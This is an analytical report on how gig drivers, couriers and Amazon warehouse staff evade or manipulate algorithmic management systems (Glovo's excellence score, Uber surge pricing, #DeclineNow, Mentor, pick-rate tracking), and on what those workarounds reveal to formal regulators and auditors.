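# Worker resistance to algorithmic management as an informal check on deployed AI

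## How software manages workers, and who checks the software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, wholly or partly without a human manager. Ride-hailing and delivery apps made it familiar, and warehouses, hospitals and offices now use versions of it. Workers evade and manipulate these systems and sometimes refuse them, which can expose what the software rewards and punishes in practice. It is much less clear how much of this already shows up in company tests and official inspections, and whether anyone has the means to act on the rest.

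### One courier's shift

Glovo, a Spanish delivery company, runs its Italian service through a subsidiary called Foodinho. Inspectors acting for Italy's data protection authority examined its system in 2022 and 2023. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes the system in enough detail to follow a courier in Florence through a shift. The rules have since changed. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) reports that a decree on platform work took effect in Italy on 2 December 2026.

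Glovo couriers booked their delivery slots days in advance. Bookings opened at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays, and couriers with a higher "excellence score" had priority. The score was based on their last 28 days of work. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45%, customer feedback for 33%, work in "high-demand" slots for 17% and no-shows for 5%. The high-demand slots totaled six hours a week, usually at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday.

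After booking a slot, couriers had to check in on the app between 25 minutes before it started and 10 minutes after. They could cancel without penalty until one minute before the start. They automatically lost the slot if they missed the check-in window, left the area, switched off location tracking or disconnected.

According to Glovo's public page *Algorithms*, the company's main dispatch algorithm, Jarvis, gathers the open orders and available couriers every few seconds. It bundles orders that one person can carry, matches the bundles to couriers, and either offers each job or queues it. Jarvis does not take couriers' personal information into account, according to the same page. In 2023 the company told the inspectors that assignment depended partly on how much charge was left in the courier's phone and how much cash the courier was carrying.

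The app also required couriers to take a selfie at random moments, which it compared with a stored photograph. Couriers who failed the check could not book further slots. An expired document or too much undeposited cash triggered an automatic suspension notice, and a person reviewed the case after the courier had sent proof. Staff handled permanent deactivations, and couriers had six days to object. Foodinho's records for 2022 showed 53,861 blocked accounts and 6,369 deactivated ones, compared with 36,545 couriers who delivered at least one order that year.

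### The six functions

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on algorithmic management and sorted employers' uses of it into six functions. Two direct the work (restrict, recommend), two evaluate it (record, rate) and two discipline the worker (replace, reward).

| Function | What the employer uses software to do | In the courier's shift |
|---|---|---|
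| Restrict | Show workers some information and options and close off others | Jarvis offers an order to the courier it has matched |
| Recommend | Prompt the choice that the employer prefers | Messages point to slots that could pay more |
| Record | Collect detailed data on the work, often in real time | Location, check-in time, cash in hand |
| Rate | Turn records and customers' opinions into a score | The excellence score |
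| Replace | Remove workers quickly and bring in others | Loss of the slot, deactivation |
| Reward | Give more work, pay or flexibility to those who comply | Priority in booking |

The same functions can also do clear good. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer messages from people in distress, used machine learning to prioritize messages. The word "ibuprofen" predicted a need for emergency help 16 times better than "suicide", and the wait for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39. Still, Kellogg and colleagues see the newer systems as a real break from the assembly line and the company rulebook, because they monitor more of the work, respond immediately, use customer ratings and run on hidden logic. They often also remove the supervisor to whom a worker could have explained what went wrong.

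Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on who is asked. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers at firms in six countries. According to the OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of firms in the United States have at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Workers give lower figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), which surveyed workers in every EU country, found that software allocates the schedules of 24% of workers and the tasks of 21%, and monitors the working hours of 37%.

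These results conflict less than they seem to. The OECD counts a firm if it has any one of fifteen tools, including one that only logs working time, whereas the European researchers asked what happens to each worker and counted monitoring separately. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, concludes that most current systems assist managers rather than acting alone, though they often still make work more intense. The Joint Research Centre classifies only 2% of EU workers as subject to strong forms of both monitoring and algorithmic management. By contrast, three-quarters of the online platform workers in the survey behind Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reported constant time tracking, and half reported surveillance of their screens.

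### From a goal to a sanction

A company cannot directly measure most of what it wants. Glovo presumably wants enough dependable couriers on the street when people order dinner, but it counts check-ins as a proxy metric, a measured quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. A courier who hasn't checked in within ten minutes of the slot's start loses the slot. The no-show also lowers the courier's score, which reduces their priority at the next booking. The check-in count does not distinguish a courier whose phone died from one who stayed in bed.

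Glovo's arithmetic also distorted the scores. It rescaled each measure across the city's whole fleet, so that the lowest courier got 0 and the highest 5. If the raw values in a city run from 4 to 5 and the rescaling is linear, a courier with a raw 4.2 gets 5 × (4.2 − 4) / (5 − 4) = 1. Small differences become large ones, and a courier whose conduct hasn't changed can get a lower score because colleagues have improved.

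The weights also matter. In Florence, a courier at the bottom of the fleet for weekend dinners scored 0.85 points (0.17 × 5) lower than one at the top, while the worst no-show record in the city lowered a score by 0.25. The "excellence" score therefore rewarded couriers more for being free on Saturday night than for turning up as promised, although a missed slot also carried its own immediate penalty.

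### Failure, breach and pay dispute

When couriers get round such a system or complain about it, a good deal hangs on what kind of trouble lies behind it.

Sometimes the system fails to do what the company itself wants, as Glovo's face check did. Glovo introduced the check to combat the illegal renting-out of accounts and the exploitation that goes with it. But bugs made the app close during the check, the server logged a failed attempt, and honest couriers risked being blocked. Glovo suspended the check in 2022 and brought it back in stages from February 2023, starting with 3.28% of active couriers, to look for errors.

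In other cases the system serves the company but breaks a legal or safety limit. Foodinho's excellence score ranked couriers as intended, but from August 2022 Italian law required companies to explain such automated systems to workers before they started. Foodinho produced no such notice until May 2023, and at least 7,405 new couriers began work without one. A delivery time that couriers could meet only by running red lights would also be a breach.

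A misaligned objective here means a target that, when software pursues it, produces results its owner did not intend or that break a legal or safety limit. System failures and breaches of those limits can both reveal one. A dispute only over pay is different, because the system may be working as its owner intends and within the law, while the worker wants a larger share.

A pay dispute can become a legal breach once a judge has ruled on it. In 2026 Glovo offered Italian couriers €14 an hour in place of €10. Vinciguerra's *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo* (2026) reports that Milan prosecutors objected that the company's algorithm decides what counts as "effective time" and excludes about three of every ten hours worked. On those figures, couriers would earn €9.80 for an hour of actual work. The pay dispute centres on a proxy metric, and the prosecutors treat it as a legal matter.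 According to Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026), they asked the court to reject Glovo's plan for leaving the judicial supervision imposed over its pay. Sky TG24's *Glovo, i rider vanno pagati anche durante attesa* (2026) reports that in September a Turin court held that a dismissed Glovo rider had been an employee and had a right to pay for time spent waiting for orders.

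### Formal oversight

Formal oversight consists of checks with a mandate and a procedure. The check closest to the system is the company's own testing. Nearly 90% of managers told the OECD that their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, software audits, risk assessments, a complaint channel or consultation with workers. The OECD calls for more research on how well these safeguards work. Among managers who use the tools, 28% said it was unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Internal tests are suited to finding system failures, because the company compares the result with its own aim, but they give it much less reason to question a target that serves it well.

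EU data protection law requires a company to write an impact assessment, an analysis of the risks, before it starts high-risk processing of personal data. The assessment can reveal a breach in advance, but only in a system that the company agrees to assess. Foodinho said it had done one for the face check, but argued that the excellence score and the deactivation process needed none because neither involved automated processing or profiling. Courts in Palermo (2023) and Turin (2024) disagreed about the automation.

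Audits examine a system already in use. When the Italian authority fined the delivery company Deliveroo in 2021, it also ordered periodic checks that the algorithms' results were correct and accurate, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Such a check can find a wrongly computed score but would miss one that is computed correctly and measures the wrong thing.

Inspectors see far more. At Foodinho, they opened the live map of couriers, queried the databases and established that the app had tracked couriers' location even when it was closed. But they lack time and a reason to come. They spent six days on site in eight months. The first visit followed press reports about Sebastian Galassi, a courier who died in a road accident during a delivery in October 2022 and whose account then received an automatic deactivation message. The last followed a report about the courier app. Eurofound's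 *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that the decision came in November 2024, with a fine of €5 million. In 2021, Garante Privacy had already found that the same company ranked couriers for slot booking without telling them.

Courts can settle disputes between inspectors and companies, including whether a system is fully automated or whether waiting counts as work. But they rely on the facts the parties present, usually long after the shift in question.

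Informal oversight is information about a system's faults that comes from people's behaviour, without a mandate or a procedure. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 cases of people responding to harm from algorithms they did not control, and they cite research in which users found harmful behaviour that formal audits had missed. Their best-known example is racial bias in the way Twitter cropped photographs, which users noticed and then tested together. The example is encouraging but applies only partly to workers, because a Twitter user can publish an experiment without risking a week's income.

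Outsiders also have less access than inspectors, so they may find a value in an app's data without being able to tell what it does. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* describes how analysts found a courier rating in the app's data that did not appear on screen or in the documentation, and calls it active. In July 2023, inspectors asked about what seems to be the same value. Company representatives first said they did not know what it meant, then explained it as a leftover from an older version, fixed at 4.5 for everyone. The inspectors confirmed the figure. They also found a table of ratings calculated from customer feedback on Italian couriers, but the company said it used such ratings only in other countries. Even the inspectors depended partly on the company's word for what the value did.

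### Resistance and workarounds

Resistance is anything workers do against a management system, from quiet evasion to refusals, complaints, strikes and lawsuits. A workaround is a form of resistance in which a worker evades or manipulates the system while appearing to work within it, so a strike is not a workaround. Deviation is a neutral term for any departure from what the software prescribed, by a worker or a manager, whatever the motive.

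Factory workers used workarounds long before software managed them. In the 1940s, the sociologist Donald Roy took a job in an American machine shop that paid by the piece, and found machinists deliberately producing less than they could. They expected that if they earned too much on a job, management would time it again and cut the rate. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which management raises a target because workers met the last one. It operates even if workers met the target by unsafe or hidden means, and it gives them a lasting motive to conceal how they really do the work.

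Michael Burawoy, another sociologist, worked in the same factory some thirty years later and found that workers treated beating the quota as a game, and that by playing it they came to accept the rules. Kellogg and colleagues draw on this idea to suggest that managers may tolerate some gaming because it helps to secure workers' consent. A workaround can also simply be a way to make a tedious shift pass or to earn more for less effort, so an observer who reads every workaround as a protest or a sign that the target is wrong will often be mistaken.

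A manager who notices a trick may not learn from it either. The machine-shop foreman who found slack could tighten the rate, or could ask why the rate had made hiding slack worthwhile. In the rest of this report, "capture" means using evidence from resistance to correct the system's objective, rather than just stopping the behaviour.

Software changes the conditions under which workers and managers contest pay and pace. The machinists Roy studied faced piece rates that changed every couple of months, and they worked close enough together to agree on a pace. An app can adjust offers and penalties continuously and separately for each worker. Many of the people it manages never meet, so they share what they know in online forums and chat groups.

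## Drivers and couriers: workarounds against dispatch, pricing and monitoring

### Job offers

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) lists the order acceptance rate among the inputs to platforms' decisions about gig workers in India, along with customer ratings, complaints, efficient travel, and regular logging in and out. The acceptance rate is a proxy for reliability, but it doesn't distinguish drivers who are avoiding work from those who decline jobs that would lose money.

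Drivers often have to answer ride requests quickly and with poor information. Drivers in *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) complained that trip details were often missing or wrong, and that precise information about the destination depended on a driver's status tier. They also worried about trips to areas where they felt unsafe. One driver was crossing a bridge at about 60 when a request appeared. Reading an offer at that speed is unsafe, and the company presumably doesn't want a crash either. No audit or inspector seems to have raised the problem before drivers did, though a few interviews can't show how often it happens.

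Many drivers decline offers they don't like. Others manipulate the app's controls. Uber's "destination filter" limits offers to trips toward a place the driver chooses, and drivers could use it twice a day. One member of a drivers' forum described switching it off and going offline a few minutes before arriving, so that the use didn't count, and repeating this many times a day. The post appears in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a 2026 study of Uber drivers in the journal *Information Systems Research*. Drivers in *Rideshare Transparency* complained that such filters rarely work as intended, so some who manipulate the settings may only be trying to get the advertised service.

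In Jakarta, drivers for Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing firm, practise what they call "account therapy". Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) describes a motorbike driver named Kejo whose account brought him mostly food deliveries, which he found hard to keep up with in the rainy season. The app seemed to learn from the jobs he accepted, so he rejected food orders and took only passengers. After about a week without work, the offers changed. Other drivers sell this as a service and keep a client's phone for a week. If Kejo understood the software correctly, it was wrongly treating the jobs he used to accept as the jobs he wanted, and correcting that small system failure cost him a week's income.

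Yuniar's *You have not arrived* reported that inaccurate maps, patchy internet and unfamiliarity with digital tools made Indonesian drivers reluctant to rely on digital navigation. Jakarta's drivers instead often ask each other for the best routes at "base camps", roadside stalls where they eat and charge their phones between jobs. Rida Qadri, a computational social scientist at MIT who studies these drivers, told the Pulitzer Center that hundreds of driver communities have grown out of the base camps.

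A wrong map is clearly a system failure, since the company, the customer and the driver all want the parcel to arrive. But when a driver finds the address anyway, the company sees a completed delivery and has little reason to suspect the map. Newspaper readers could learn of the errors from Yuniar, but there is no sign that an auditor or regulator had investigated them.

### Declining low offers together

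In 2019 two drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos had noticed that when a driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to someone else for slightly more, typically an extra 25 cents. They asked drivers to refuse any order that paid less than $7. Any driver can decline an order, but the campaign was a workaround as well as a refusal because it used declining to raise pay from inside the app.

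A driver who declines an order may not benefit, because the raise goes to whoever gets the next offer. Computer scientists have modeled the campaign to work out when declining pays. The model has a fixed pool of drivers, and one order arrives per time step. The app offers the order to a random idle driver at a base rate. If the driver declines, the app adds a fixed amount and again picks a random idle driver, who may be the one who just refused. This repeats until somebody accepts. Campaigners decline offers below the campaign's threshold, and all other drivers accept any offer. Whoever takes the order is then busy for a fixed time.

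Suppose the base rate is $5, the threshold is $7, each refusal adds $1, and half of the idle drivers are campaigners.

- At $5, there is a 1/2 chance that the offer reaches a non-campaigner, who takes it.
- If not, the app offers $6, and a non-campaigner takes the order at that price with an overall chance of 1/4.
- In the remaining quarter of cases the price reaches $7 and anyone will accept, so campaigners and non-campaigners each get the order with a chance of 1/8.

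The average order now pays $5.75 instead of $5, but campaigners deliver only one order in eight, and the other drivers collect most of the benefit. In general, if a share *q* of the idle drivers are campaigners and an order needs *Z* refusals to reach the threshold, a campaigner gets it with probability *q*^(*Z*+1). Small raises make that probability much lower because the order needs more refusals. If each refusal adds 25 cents to a $4 order, it takes 12 refusals to reach $7. A campaigner would then get about one such order in 8,000 if half of the idle drivers were campaigners, and only about one in four even if nine in ten were.

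These odds apply when several drivers are idle. When drivers are scarce, the app has at most one idle driver available, and if that driver is a campaigner, the app has to keep raising the offer until it reaches $7. Each driver who declines low offers then earns more. If each order covers six miles at a cost of 60 cents a mile, a $4 order leaves 40 cents after costs and a $7 order leaves $3.40. At two orders an hour, the campaigner earns $6.80 an hour after costs and a driver who accepts everything earns 80 cents.

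When there are surplus drivers, declining low-paying orders raises campaigners' earnings only if the surplus is small and most drivers take part, because the remaining drivers are then too busy to accept every such order. In the model, average earnings across all drivers still rise, even when campaigners earn less than the rest. Campaigners could reduce the surplus by agreeing to work in shifts, although this takes more coordination than declining orders.

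Delivery and ride-hailing apps usually have plenty of surplus drivers, which makes the campaign less likely to work. The model also leaves out factors that matter in practice, since it assumes that customers wait as long as it takes and that the company never punishes a low acceptance rate or recruits more drivers. In a test run by drivers in a Facebook group, those who accepted every offer grossed $12.41 an hour and those who declined selectively grossed $21.15. However, nobody assigned the drivers at random, and the selective ones may have worked better hours or neighborhoods. In 2023 James Farrar, who campaigns for gig workers, reported refusing one Deliveroo job for 90 minutes while the offer climbed from £6.04 to £9.20. This supports the idea that refusals raise the pay offered, but it also suggests that the customer waited a long time for the order.

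I'd call #DeclineNow a pay dispute, since

 
the app was apparently looking for the lowest pay that somebody would accept, as its owner intended. The refusals do carry information, because they show how many offers fall below what drivers will take once they have paid for fuel. No formal check appears to have found this first. As Williams and Rani (2026), in *Resilience through resistance*, point out, platform workers' classification as self-employed keeps them outside standard labor protections, so few inspectors had a reason to look.

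### Surge pricing

An Uber fare combines a base fare, which depends on time and distance, with a surge fee when requests exceed the supply of drivers. Higher prices should persuade some passengers to wait and bring more drivers out. The software can't observe who is willing to drive, so it uses the number of drivers with their apps switched on as a proxy.

According to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers would gather in the waiting lot at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, D.C. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two to push up the price, then switched them on again. In *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019), a driver said they timed this to landings and gained a surge of $10, $12 or sometimes $19. The drivers said their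 pay no longer covered their expenses and Uber was taking 35% to 40%. Lyft replied that most drivers averaged $20 an hour.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used game theory to explain why this works. In their simplest case, two drivers compete for passengers, who number between one and two on average. A driver who has gone offline can return and take a passenger at the higher fare before the price falls, but if there is only one passenger, the other driver may already have taken them. The table applies their formula to invented prices: a base fare of $10 and a surge fee that reaches $20 when neither driver is online.

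| What the two drivers do | Average earnings with 1.8 passengers | Average earnings with 1.2 passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $9.00 each | $6.00 each |
| One switches off | $15.11 for that driver, $18.89 for the other | $2.67 for that driver, $13.33 for the other |
| Both switch off | $27.00 each | $18.00 each |

With 1.8 passengers, each driver does better by switching off whatever the other does, but with 1.2, a driver who switches off does better only if the other does too. Drivers can arrange this much more easily in a waiting lot where they can see and talk to each other. They have less reason to switch off if passengers give up when the fare rises.

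Schröder and colleagues looked for the same behaviour elsewhere by collecting about 28 million Uber price estimates in May and June 2019, covering 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National, they found repeated late-evening surges that didn't follow the passenger capacity of arriving planes. Prices moved similarly in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. They consider deliberate log-offs a likely explanation, but they had no data on which drivers were online, so the evidence outside Washington is indirect.

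The drivers were motivated by a pay dispute, but their trick also exposed a failure in the system. The surge fee, which was meant to bring more drivers out, was paying them to make themselves unavailable, at passengers' expense. Uber may already have known. It told ABC News that the practice was not widespread and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lior Zalmanson, a researcher at the University of Haifa, had found drivers trying to coordinate surges in 2016 and 2017, and thought Uber could probably tell an artificial surge from a real one. But it was academics and a local television station that made the practice public, and no regulator or outside auditor seems to have done so earlier.

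Some pay tricks are much harder to defend. Uber drivers can claim a cancellation fee after waiting five minutes at the pickup point for a passenger who doesn't turn up. A forum post in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* recommends taking advantage of passengers who call to say they are somewhere else. The driver turns off location sharing at the official pickup point, goes to watch the passenger from a safe distance and cancels when the timer runs out. The passenger loses both the ride and the fee. This is also a system failure, because the timer and location record don't establish that the driver tried to meet anyone. But the driver has no grievance about the pickup rule and is just taking a stranger's money. A passenger's complaint could reveal the problem if somebody at the company compared it with the trip data.

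### False locations, shared accounts and invented deliveries

Dispatch software treats a phone's location as the driver's location. In Jakarta, drivers with programming skills have built unofficial apps called *tuyul*, after a spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals money for its owner. The most popular kind sends Gojek a false GPS location, and the Pulitzer Center reported more than half a million downloads. Drivers can use it to rest while appearing to work, or to appear to be waiting in a busy area without joining the crowd there.

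One reason drivers used apps to evade Gojek's software is that it penalized them for inactivity, even when they were sick with covid. A rule that pushes sick people to carry passengers on a motorbike comes close to breaching a safety limit, and may breach it. Gojek's parent company said that it offered drivers sick pay and health insurance. The law gave drivers little protection, and no formal check seems to have dealt with the penalty before drivers began to evade it. The same apps also helped healthy drivers reach a higher account level faster, so the number of downloads doesn't show how many drivers were ill, how many were tired and how many just wanted better jobs.

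False locations can also hurt other drivers. If the software sends an order to a driver who only seems to be outside the restaurant, someone who really is there loses it and the customer probably waits longer. In the United States, drivers for Amazon's gig delivery service, Flex, hung phones in trees and linked them to their own to get location-based offers before other drivers. This didn't improve working conditions overall, because the same jobs went to different people.

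Account sharing breaks the link between a login and a person. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* describes Indian workers who let others work under their logins, and platforms that use computer vision and location tracking to catch them. The customer may get a driver whom the company has never checked. The person doing the work may also be exploited, which Glovo gave as one reason for its face check in Italy. Companies knew about account sharing well before these studies, so they learned little new about their systems from it.

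Workers in India objected to platforms that tracked their location without their consent, even when the app was off. In a formal check, inspectors in Italy had already found the same kind of fault in the app of another company, Glovo.

At the company studied in *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), some parcel drivers recorded failed delivery attempts that they had never made. The customer gets no parcel, and the seller may get the blame. Pay doesn't seem to explain the false entries, because the drivers' wages were mostly fixed and the variable part was too small to matter much. Drivers were more likely to fake an attempt when a false entry for that parcel could easily escape notice.

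The company had found this system failure itself. It audited failed deliveries and sellers' complaints every day, tested entries against four conditions and reported the false ones to the drivers and their delivery centers. The audit could show that an entry was false, but not whether the driver had been lazy or had been given more parcels than anyone could deliver.

### Safety apps and cameras

Amazon delivers many of its parcels through small contractors, which employ the drivers and use Amazon's vans, routes and targets. In 2021 many of these drivers had to use Mentor, a phone app that scored their driving from 100 to 850 based on acceleration, braking, cornering, speeding and phone use. Contractors could earn bonuses if their drivers averaged above 800, and they also earned more by delivering packages on time.

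Some contractors found a way to get both good driving scores and fast deliveries. Vice's *Amazon Drivers Are Instructed to Drive Recklessly to Meet Delivery Quotas* drew on interviews with drivers in five states and messages from their dispatchers. Drivers would start the day carefully with the app on, earn a good score, then log out and speed up, although Amazon required them to stay logged in for the whole route. A dispatcher near Atlanta told drivers on ten-hour shifts to stay logged in for two hours, "no more no less". One near Detroit wrote that everyone signed out at 11 a.m., less than halfway through the shift for a driver who had started at 7:20.

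The drivers often had little choice, because the instruction came from the people who employed them. One driver in Michigan said the contractor pressed drivers to finish a ten-hour route in seven hours. Two others said their companies told them not to record defects in their vans, because Amazon would take the vans off the road. An owner of a delivery company near Seattle called the log-offs unethical but complained that Amazon paid too little for what it asked.

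This is the clearest breach of a safety limit among the cases here. Amazon wanted both fast deliveries and safe driving, but at these companies it got fast deliveries and misleadingly good safety scores. The workaround also made the roads more dangerous for people who weren't involved. Amazon called the conduct unacceptable and said that more than 90% of drivers finished ahead of schedule while following every safety procedure. If that figure came from the company's own monitoring, it would have missed whatever happened after drivers logged out. Mentor was a formal check, but the contractors had disabled it, and journalists made the problem public.

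Drivers also complained that Mentor made mistakes. It could record a phone sliding around the van as "distracted driving", which gave even careful drivers a reason to switch the app off.

Amazon began installing cameras in delivery vans in 2021. According to Fortune (2023), they have four lenses, record all the time and flag 16 kinds of safety violation, including speeding, hard braking and missed stop signs. The cameras also made mistakes, such as deducting points when another vehicle cut a driver off, according to Privacy International's *AI cameras score Amazon delivery drivers*. Business Insider reported that some drivers put stickers over the cameras and others wore sunglasses so the software wouldn't flag their eye movements as distraction. A driver in Kentucky described the managers' attitude as "don't ask, don't tell".

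A sticker over the camera doesn't show whether the driver wanted to avoid false alarms, have some privacy or drive too fast. The sunglasses are more informative because they affect only the measurement that drivers thought was wrong and leave the rest of the camera's view intact.

A formal check on the cameras began six months before the drivers' accounts of false alarms appeared in the press. S&P Global reported that in March 2021 a group of US senators asked Amazon whether the cameras could put unsafe pressure on drivers and invade their privacy. But the senators had no test results showing that the software blamed drivers for other people's mistakes.

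*Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) reported in November that drivers were still fighting monitoring that they say keeps them working at breakneck speed. Amazon also plans to give drivers glasses with cameras. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these will photograph customers' homes and that customers can't opt out. Amazon says it has never intended the glasses for surveillance.

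### Who can afford to resist

Some drivers are more likely than others to try these workarounds. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* examined why some Uber drivers resist and others don't. Its researchers worked with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' advocacy organization. They used software to narrow nearly a million forum posts from 2015 to 2021 down to about 21,000 relevant ones. They also interviewed 18 drivers, discussed their findings with a panel of 15, and reviewed 167 videos and 275 sets of release notes for Uber's app.

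*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* found that resistance depends on three kinds of resources: knowledge of how the algorithm behaves, often learned from other drivers; alternatives, such as a second app; and ways for drivers to make themselves heard, including records of what happened to them and contacts with other drivers. It links these resources to three kinds of practice. "Self-optimizing" covers most of the tricks described above, "distancing" means depending less on one platform, and "confronting" includes complaints and protests.

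Drivers can run out of workarounds. One interviewee drove full time from 2015 to 2021. When fares fell, he noticed in an online forum that other drivers were still making money, but they wouldn't explain how in public because they believed the companies were reading the forum. He learned the methods in private groups and began waiting where he expected a surge, turning on his app only when it started. This worked until Uber changed the system. He couldn't find another method that paid, so he trained for a different job and quit.

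Martin Adam, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss* that a lack of resistance doesn't automatically mean consent. That seems right, and it matters to anyone hoping to learn about a system's faults from workarounds. A driver with one app, no savings and no contacts may have the worst experience of the software and leave the least evidence of it. The threat of punishment also keeps workers quiet. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* said that some Indian platforms had deactivated workers who raised concerns or joined protests.

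The Uber study has a similar limitation because it recruited interviewees through the forum, advocacy groups and personal referrals, which are more likely to reach drivers who resist than those who don't. All of the interviewees drove in the United States and had to find for themselves some of the knowledge and contacts that the base camps in Jakarta give even to new drivers.

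## Warehouse staff: workarounds against speed and idle-time tracking

Unlike most drivers, warehouse workers share a building with their colleagues and answer to a human manager, but software still times much of what they do. The best-documented cases come from Amazon's fulfillment centers, where the company stores goods and packs orders.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnography among American workers. EunJeong Cheon, who did the fieldwork, followed two Reddit forums and a Discord channel that workers ran, then interviewed 16 members, each from a different warehouse. She had no access to the warehouses. Many people she approached turned her down, some because they suspected she worked for Amazon. The study is good evidence that particular tricks exist, but it can't show how common they are.

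The US Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions (HELP) spent 18 months investigating injuries in the same warehouses. Its report, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), draws on 135 interviews with workers and a small number of internal Amazon documents. Majority staff wrote it under the chairman, Bernie Sanders. The workers volunteered to be interviewed and the report is openly hostile to Amazon, but it quotes the company's own research at length.

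### From scans to discipline

Products, shelves, bins and employee badges have barcodes. A "stower", who puts goods on the shelves, scans a badge at the start of the shift and then scans every item and its place on the shelf. A "picker" takes goods off the shelves to fill orders, scanning in the same way. The software calculates three measures from the times of these scans.

The rate is the number of items a worker handles per hour. Workers in the online forums described a target of just over 200 picks an hour for new staff and 420 in busy seasons. Some workers told the Senate staff about higher targets, including 600 an hour for sealing small packages by machine. That is one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

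Amazon uses the manufacturing term "takt time" for the average time between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, including time spent on toilet trips, stretching and machine faults. Because these pauses count, a 13-second average is equivalent to a rate of about 277 items an hour (3,600 seconds divided by 13).

Time off task measures longer gaps. Amazon told the committee in 2024 that it first records "unknown idle time", when a worker is inactive without a valid reason or has logged off for at least 30 minutes in total. More than an hour of this in one shift counts as time off task. Under an earlier definition, any unplanned gap of five minutes or more qualified. Cheon's interviewees thought that a gap of even two or three minutes could attract attention, and they planned their breaks around that.

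All three measures are proxies for useful work, and they miss much of it. Workers who restock packing stations or teach new hires produce few scans, so someone has to enter that work by hand. One trainer explained that the computer would otherwise show these workers as doing nothing.

Each week Amazon compares workers with colleagues doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may receive a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this rarely happens. In 2020 the process applied only to workers who also reached no more than half their expected rate, and the committee couldn't establish whether that condition still holds. If it doesn't, some workers are always at risk of a warning, however fast the whole building works. Amazon's statement that it has no "fixed quotas" may be literally true, because the threshold for a warning depends on how fast colleagues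 work.

Workers can receive separate warnings for idle time. In December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in Washington State attributed 48 minutes of idle time to several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

### Better numbers from the same work

The software sends each picker along a route through the shelves. Workers call it "cherry-picking" when a picker logs out of the scanner to avoid a route that is too spread out. The picker waits about five minutes, until the software has given the route to somebody else, then logs back in and probably gets a better one.

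Suppose two routes have 100 items each, but one takes 40 minutes and the other 20. The table uses these invented figures to show what happens when the first picker, who has the long route, swaps it for the short one. It counts the five minutes spent logged out as working time.

| | Routes as first assigned | After the first picker logs out |
|---|---|---|
| First picker | 100 items in 40 minutes (150 an hour) | 100 items in 25 minutes (240 an hour) |
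| Second picker | 100 items in 20 minutes (300 an hour) | 100 items in 40 minutes (150 an hour) |
| Both together | 200 items in 60 minutes of labor (200 an hour) | 200 items in 65 minutes of labor (185 an hour) |

The first picker's recorded rate goes from well below a target of 200 to well above it, while the pair's real output falls by about 8%. If the software ignores the time spent logged out, the first picker's recorded rate rises further, to 300. The second picker may now get the warning despite having done nothing wrong.

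The trick works because the target does not account for distance. Amazon presumably wants fast picking across the whole building, so a score that pickers can raise by delaying an order is a failure of the system as well as a grievance for workers.

Counting large and small items equally causes similar trouble. One worker would pick a large quantity of chocolate bars first to build up a high rate, which left more time for bulky items such as popcorn machines. This does no obvious harm as long as someone still picks the bulky items. Another worker suggested a more direct solution: rewarding people for handling large items and for dealing with faulty ones that they can't finish processing.

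The chocolate-bar picker also had a cart with a printer. The worker printed the barcodes for items and shelf locations and could then scan them all in one place, instead of walking to each shelf when the software required it. Pickers otherwise "keep making the same trips back and forth", the worker said. If so, the software is wasting their time and Amazon's money. But the location scan is presumably there to confirm that the picker has gone to the right shelf, and it can't do that if the picker scans a reprinted barcode.

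A stower with ten copies of a book is supposed to scan each copy, shelve it and scan the shelf before starting on the next. One stower instead scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved all ten books in a pile. Part of the gain in speed is real, since one reach replaces ten, which suggests the official sequence is needlessly slow for identical items. But a stower who miscounts could leave Amazon selling a book that isn't on the shelf. The stower who used this trick called mismatches between recorded and actual stock Amazon's "biggest issue".

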